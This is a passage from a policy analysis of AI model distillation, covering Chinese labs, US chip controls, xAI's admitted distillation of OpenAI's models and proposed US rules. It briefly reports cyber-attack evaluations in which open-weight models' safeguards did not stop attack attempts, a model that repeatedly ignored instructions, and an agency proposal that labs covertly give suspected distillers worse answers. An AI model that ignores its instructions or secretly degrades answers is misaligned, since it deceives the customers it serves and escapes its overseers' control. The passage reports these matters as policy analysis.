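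Distillation also doesn't provide the computing power needed to serve customers. A Chinese developer must use its own or rented chips to answer every question to its chatbot, regardless of what the model learned from Claude. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, has said it is "pushing every chip to its limit just to serve inference", which means answering users' requests. Its co-founder Tang Jie said in early 2026 that the gap with the US might be widening.

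Chinese labs also go to great lengths to get chips, which they would have less reason to do if distillation were a substitute. According to Just Security, a senior US official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Other labs have rented computing power abroad or physically carried their training data to data centres in Southeast Asia.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets chip rental. Companies now need licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Before the rule, Chinese labs could use Nvidia's chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more,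 if it loses that access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

Moonshot's prediction suggests that distillation is not a good substitute for chips, since otherwise the company could distill more and keep its present pace. Moonshot has an interest in making the rule sound harmful, but its fear is consistent with Zhipu's complaints and with other labs' efforts to get chips.

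Distillation is also only one of several things that weaken the controls. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises Congress on China, credits Chinese labs with advances in model design and training that are now standard across the industry. The Trump administration also loosened the controls in January, when it replaced its presumption against selling Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese commercial buyers with case-by-case review. Distillation lets a Chinese lab do more with the chips it has, which weakens American policy, but the lab still needs a great many chips.

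### Open weights and the spread of hacking ability

American labs can ban customers who misuse their models, but this is impossible when people download a model and run it themselves. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI reported banning a ChatGPT account linked to Chinese law enforcement after its user tried to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. Remler argues that open-weight Chinese models will benefit Russia, Iran, North Korea and criminal groups, and that fine-tuning can remove even strong safeguards at very little cost.

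The best evidence for this concern comes from tests of hacking ability. In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. But the network had no active defenders. Kimi K3 was also tested on 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. It never achieved the most dangerous result, running code of its own choosing, while the best American models did so on 20 of the flaws.

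*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, took those results as a sign that the alarm about open-weight models might exceed the threat. Later tests of GLM-5.3 weakened that objection. The security firm Irregular found in October that the model could complete 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result it had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

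Defenders have less and less time to prepare. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Anthropic used such a delay in April 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview and gave it first to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. About five months later, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar abilities had arrived. They also acknowledged that GLM-5.3 could help defenders, presumably including some who had no access to Mythos.

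But these abilities spread when a lab publishes its model's weights. A lab that publishes a powerful hacking model creates the same danger whether it distilled the model or developed it alone, and a distiller that keeps its weights private does not create it. Distillation adds to the problem only if it lets a lab publish a dangerous model sooner than it otherwise would have.

Distillation may help less with hacking than with other skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did badly at exploits. One plausible reason is that the public versions of American models refuse much of this work, so a distiller can't collect many examples. If so, GLM-5.3's skill at exploits probably comes more from Z.ai's own training than from Claude. Distillation could still have helped indirectly, since a model that programs well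 is also better at finding flaws in programs.

### What Musk's admission changes

Musk's testimony provides no evidence about whether distilling American models strengthens China's military or undermines chip controls. xAI is an American company with ample computing power, so its distillation neither helped China's military nor got around an export rule.

Musk's admission undercuts the idea that distilling an American model is itself a sign of hostility. In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI called the Chinese companies' distillation "aggressive, malicious, and targeted", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. xAI used the same basic technique, presumably to build a better chatbot, and a Chinese company may have had the same motive. To show a threat to national security, officials need to say who will use the resulting model and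 what it can do. Cheung proposes similar tests for adversarial distillation: which capabilities the developer distilled, who took part, and whether they tried to hide where the model came from. xAI's reported use of Claude through personal accounts involved some concealment, but xAI has no known ties to China's military.

The concerns about safeguards and open weights do not depend on a lab's nationality. If Grok learned dangerous skills from OpenAI's models and xAI gave it weaker safeguards, someone planning an attack could ask Grok for help that ChatGPT would refuse. American authorities would have more power over xAI than over Moonshot, since they can investigate xAI and take it to court, but that power would help little once xAI had published a model's weights. xAI has published the weights of at least one model, though Musk did not say which versions of Grok were distilled from OpenAI's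 models.

OpenAI's capabilities could also reach China through Grok. The agencies say that Chinese companies have distilled Grok, and Grok's business terms, unlike OpenAI's, don't exclude Chinese customers in general. A Chinese lab might therefore get abilities from Grok that originally came from ChatGPT, and OpenAI would see no suspicious traffic. Nobody has traced such a case, and some of the ability would probably be lost at each step.

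The US government regards xAI as important to national security. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued, alleging that xAI ran the gas turbines powering its data centres near Memphis without the required permits. In June 2026, less than two months after Musk's testimony, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines* quotes the department's argument that the suit "threatens American national, economic, and energy security" by seeking to cut off power for AI that supports military operations. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in a statement that the military relies on just four AI models, including Grok, for critical work on its classified networks. Bisnow's *DOJ Urges Court To Drop Suit Against Elon Musk's Colossus Data Center* reports that the department's lawyers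 said the military had used Grok in Iran and needed such infrastructure to "keep pace with adversaries".

Government lawyers were trying to win a case about air pollution, which gave them reason to emphasise Grok's importance but not to discuss how xAI had trained it. Their position is consistent with the accusations against Chinese labs if the government's main concern is which country's military benefits. It is harder to reconcile with Kratsios's warning that distilled models rest on fragile foundations and lack security measures. If officials believe distillation leaves models with these weaknesses, they have particular reason to look for them in Grok, because the US military relies on it.

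## Which rules have been proposed and whom they would bind

A rule against distillation could target the technique itself, the breach of a lab's terms, the deception used to get the answers, or the nationality of the company doing it. Whether it would apply to xAI depends largely on which of these it targets.

Neither the White House nor any of the main bills in Congress proposes to ban distillation. The White House's April memorandum, NSTM-4, recognises that distillation has a legitimate role, including in developing open-weight models, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from IAPS, a think tank that wants stronger action. A ban would apply to xAI and DeepSeek, but also to Google, which distils its own Gemini models, and Nvidia, which trained on R1's answers with DeepSeek's permission.

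### The main bill in Congress

The most far-reaching bill is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it with John Moolenaar on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 a week later. In June Huizenga offered the text again as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). It had apparently not become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in a student journal article, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

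The bill targets "model extraction attacks", in which someone extracts a closed model's capabilities, without authorisation, to build or improve another model. The distiller must also get around access controls or regional limits, use fraudulent or misrepresented credentials, or break terms that specifically forbid training another model on the outputs. Breaking such terms is enough, so xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models probably meets the definition, even if xAI used its own name and paid for every answer.

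However, the bill's penalties could not apply to xAI, because they cover only an "entity of concern", which must be a "foreign person or entity". The bill also protects only models with American owners.

Under the bill, any foreign person or company, Chinese or not, that carries out a model extraction attack of any size counts as an entity of concern. Suppose a start-up in Paris buys a few thousand answers from OpenAI in its own name and trains a competing chatbot on them. The US government could put it on a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", and the president could freeze its American assets. An American company that took millions of answers through false accounts would face neither penalty. Because the sanctions are optional, officials could ignore the Paris start-up, and probably would.

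Officials would have 180 days after the bill became law to assess who had carried out such attacks. A committee of export-control officials would then vote on whether to add distillers to the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that restricts exports of American technology to listed companies.

This vote would cover only attacks that happen after the assessment is complete. It is due within 210 days of the bill becoming law, so if the assessment takes the full 180 days, the first vote would cover about a month of conduct. DeepSeek's alleged distillation of OpenAI's models for R1 would be too old for both the vote and the public list, which covers the past year. The bill would still let the president impose sanctions for earlier attacks. According to Just Security, the Commerce and Treasury Departments already have tools for blacklisting companies without the bill.

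The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) supports the bill because it would close a loophole in the chip controls. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) also supports the bill but wants changes to protect legitimate research. Under the bill, a foreign academic who distilled a closed American model in breach of its terms would be an entity of concern.

According to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), critics mainly object that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that differ between companies and change often. The critics would instead require deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want officials to publish a summary of the evidence against each listed company, because the list might otherwise rest on the AI companies' own accusations.

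The critics are right about the terms of service, because as the bill stands, an American lab could widen a federal offence by changing the terms on its website. SpaceXSI's business terms ban unapproved training on Grok's output, even for tools that do not compete with it. A foreign hospital that used Grok's answers without approval to train a tool for sorting its own records would therefore meet the bill's definition of an attacker.

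IAPS recommends toughening the bill by having Congress deem the foreign companies identified under it to have engaged in significant theft of trade secrets, which would help make sanctions available under a 2022 intellectual property law. American courts have not settled whether distillation is trade secret theft. Congress would be deciding that question by statute for foreign companies only, and it would remain open whether xAI had stolen anything by the same conduct.

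### Worse answers for suspected distillers

In NSTM-4, the administration promised to share information with American AI companies about who was distilling their models and how, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign distillers accountable. The memorandum creates no offence or penalty. Uren thought the promises reasonable but too weak to stop Chinese labs, and compared them to measures that had failed during 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft. He was most disappointed that the memorandum left out chip export controls, although the government has since tightened the rules on renting chips.

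The September advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA put some of those promises into practice. It advises labs to look for new accounts that reach their usage limit immediately, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and groups of accounts that behave alike. These signs do not depend on nationality, so a lab that looked for them might also catch an American company.

The agencies' most controversial recommendation is that labs quietly give suspected distillers worse answers. According to SecureWorld, a lab could reduce the depth of the model's reasoning, have it reach the right answer by a different route, or vary its style. The lab would not tell the customer, because a distiller who knew could switch to another account.

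Labs could also give worse answers to honest customers by mistake. Suppose a lab has a million heavy users, of whom 25,000 are distillers, and its detection system catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. The lab would then give worse answers to 22,500 distillers and 19,500 honest customers. Those customers would pay full price for a worse service, and they couldn't appeal because they wouldn't know they had been flagged.

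How much harm this does depends on the method. A customer loses little if the answer is correct but reached by an unusual route, but may act on a mistake if the reasoning is shallower. The agencies want labs to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any change. But an evaluator who opens an ordinary account to see what customers get may look like a distiller, receive altered answers and publish misleading results.

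*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, a paper by Javaheri and colleagues, suggests that worse answers may not stop a determined distiller either. A lab with good evidence would do better to close the account openly, and one with weak evidence could ask the customer to verify its identity. Neither option secretly gives honest customers worse answers.

Another bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, October 2026). The bill covers attacks by entities from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, and NIST's director could designate others. One sponsor, Pat Harrigan, believes China is choosing to stay six to twelve months behind while American companies spend heavily,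 so that it can overtake them if the American market falters. He thinks distillation lets China do this for 5 to 10% of the cost.

NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that helps open models improve. The standards would bind nobody, but if a lab used them to block networks of false accounts, those defences would work against American distillers too.

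### Pooling information about distillers

A distiller that loses access to Claude can move to GPT or Gemini, and no single lab sees all of a campaign spread across several companies. The advisory therefore calls on labs, cloud companies and intermediaries to share intelligence. But these companies are also competitors, and antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree to.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share some information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. According to a Just Security article, Bloomberg reported in April that they shared little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed. The article says courts would probably accept narrow sharing of security information under the "rule of reason", which weighs a practice's benefits against its harm to competition. But each arrangement would need its own analysis, and cautious company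 lawyers would slow it down.

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission addressed a similar worry about cybersecurity by stating that antitrust law should not block legitimate information sharing. Congress added a statutory protection in 2015. The Law Reform Institute, where Just Security's author works, has asked the two agencies for a similar statement on AI.

A bill from July 2026, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would protect labs by statute. George Whitesides and Bob Latta introduced it in the House, and Adam Schiff and Jim Banks in the Senate. A one-page summary from Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), describes the protection as an affirmative defence. Someone could still sue the labs, which would then have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address a covered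 security risk. They would also have to notify the Justice Department before any coordinated action. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would remain illegal.

Besides addressing distillation, the bill would let labs agree to delay or limit the release of high-risk models, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*. The requirement to notify the government matters more for these agreements, because competitors agreeing to hold back products threatens competition much more than sharing a list of suspicious payment details.

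xAI would be a hard case. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pooled their evidence about it and all cut it off, xAI could plausibly complain of a boycott by its three main competitors. The bill might not protect them, because Schiff's summary describes the covered threats as coming from "adversaries". The labs could reduce the risk by sharing only technical signs of evasion, such as the addresses of proxy servers, and leaving each company to decide for itself whom to block.

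### Blacklists, sanctions and Chinese models

Putting DeepSeek or Moonshot on the Entity List would make it harder for them to buy American technology. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, doubts that listing them or imposing financial sanctions would deter distillation that the Chinese state approves of, since companies might accept the penalties and continue. Chinese labs already face restrictions on advanced chips, the American product they most want.

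Just Security supports the penalties but acknowledges that they would affect American companies. Cloud providers would have to screen their customers for links to blacklisted labs. Full sanctions would go further, disrupting payments, hosting and licensing, and would raise difficult questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, such as Cursor, which built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Sanctioning Moonshot could therefore cause trouble for a company connected to Musk, for reasons unrelated to xAI's own distillation.

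Some politicians want to restrict Chinese models themselves. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models (covered in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, November 2026). The chairs gave Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker as examples. They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models.

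Those restrictions would apply even to a Chinese model whose developer had never sent a prompt to an American lab's model. They make sense if the concern is hidden flaws or dependence on a Chinese supplier, but they would do little to discourage distillation, because a company that stopped would still be restricted. IAPS proposes a similar limit for federal agencies, with exceptions for national security and research.

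Talks in Chengdu in July 2026 did not settle the dispute, and China has since threatened countermeasures while offering further discussion. Just Security argues that optional sanctions would suit such negotiations better than mandatory ones, because the president could hold them back in return for a verifiable promise to stop.

### The case against new restrictions

By contrast, Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, said "I would do nothing" when asked in September what regulators should do about distillation, according to Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026), which quotes CNBC and TechCrunch. He added that there could be "an American distillation regime", in which smaller American labs would be free to distil frontier models and release open-weight ones.

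Tan wants American labs to be able to distil openly, as ordinary customers, and does not defend the use of stolen credentials. He thinks frontier labs overreach when they dictate what customers do with answers those customers have paid for, especially since the labs trained on other people's work without asking permission. He most fears that one company will get so far ahead that it alone controls the most powerful AI.

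The government could adopt Tan's idea by making the labs' training bans unenforceable. The European Union's 2009 Software Directive is a partial precedent, because it voids contract terms that forbid certain kinds of reverse engineering, such as taking a program apart to make another one work with it. But the directive does not let a company use what it learns to copy the original program, whereas Tan would let a distiller build a competitor.

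One objection is that frontier labs would earn less from each new model. Tan accepts that they need to charge more than open-weight labs to stay in business, and calls the balance "a tightrope". He has an interest in the outcome because Y Combinator invests in start-ups that would benefit from cheaper models. Still, his proposal would help produce the American open models that the House chairs want, and labs that distilled openly would at least pay for the answers.

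According to China's Ministry of Commerce, nearly 200 American start-ups have asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. A small company can't afford to train such a model, but it can download one, adapt it and run it on its own machines without sending its customers' data to anyone. The House chairs found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. Cutting off access would penalise start-ups that had not distilled anything, and many would have to rely on frontier labs that forbid them to build competing models.

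The start-ups' argument is strong against a general ban but weaker against the chairs' recommendations, which concern federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure. Under those recommendations, a company that makes a shopping app could keep using Kimi or Qwen.

The government could also leave the labs to protect their own services. They know their traffic best, they profit from keeping competitors out, and they can close an account without proving theft or asking where the customer comes from. Anthropic has already cut off xAI and OpenAI. But xAI's engineers reportedly found other routes to Claude, and OpenAI failed to stop DeepSeek after a year of trying. Just Security argues that private defences will never be enough, because Chinese labs gain a lot from distillation and risk little by trying again. The government could partly answer that objection, without a rule about nationality, by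 helping labs trace networks of false accounts.

### The rules applied to three cases

The table shows how each kind of rule would apply to xAI's use of OpenAI's models, xAI's reported use of Claude, and DeepSeek's alleged use of OpenAI's models. It assumes the press reports about Claude and OpenAI's accusations against DeepSeek are accurate.

| Rule | xAI and OpenAI | xAI and Claude | DeepSeek and OpenAI |
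|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the technique | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| Ban on distilling in breach of terms | Probably applies | Applies | Applies |
| Ban on distilling by deception or evasion | Unknown | Applies after January 2026, if training continued | Applies |
| H.R. 8283's penalties | Do not apply | Do not apply | Apply |
| Limits on Chinese models | Do not apply | Do not apply | Apply, even without distillation |
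| Tan's freedom to distil openly | Protects xAI if it used its own accounts | Would not protect evasion of the block | Would not protect disguised access |

A ban on distilling in breach of terms would cover both xAI and DeepSeek, but it would treat a customer who pays openly the same as one who uses a thousand false accounts. A ban on deception or evasion would distinguish between those customers. It might not cover xAI's distillation of OpenAI's models, depending on how xAI got the answers, but it would cover xAI's use of Claude if xAI's engineers kept training on it after Anthropic had cut off their access. Of these rules, it comes closest to addressing what American officials say they object to, provided it applies to everyone. Congress could let labs sue American companies that break it and reserve sanctions for foreign ones, but none of the three bills does this.

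H.R. 8283, which targets foreign distillers, opens by describing model extraction as a threat to national security, foreign policy, and American companies' intellectual property and competitiveness. The intellectual property concern applies to xAI too, because OpenAI loses as much when the distiller is American. The competitiveness concern applies less, because xAI's gain at OpenAI's expense stays within the American industry.

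National security is the best reason for treating xAI differently, because xAI has no known ties to China's military. But the bill doesn't require officials to find that a distiller has military ties or that its model is dangerous, and it covers the start-up in Paris as well as DeepSeek. If that is why xAI is spared, Congress should limit the penalties to foreign companies that threaten national security.

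OpenAI can sue xAI in US courts, which could justify different penalties for American and foreign companies, but it wouldn't justify leaving American companies out of the government's assessment of who is distilling American models.
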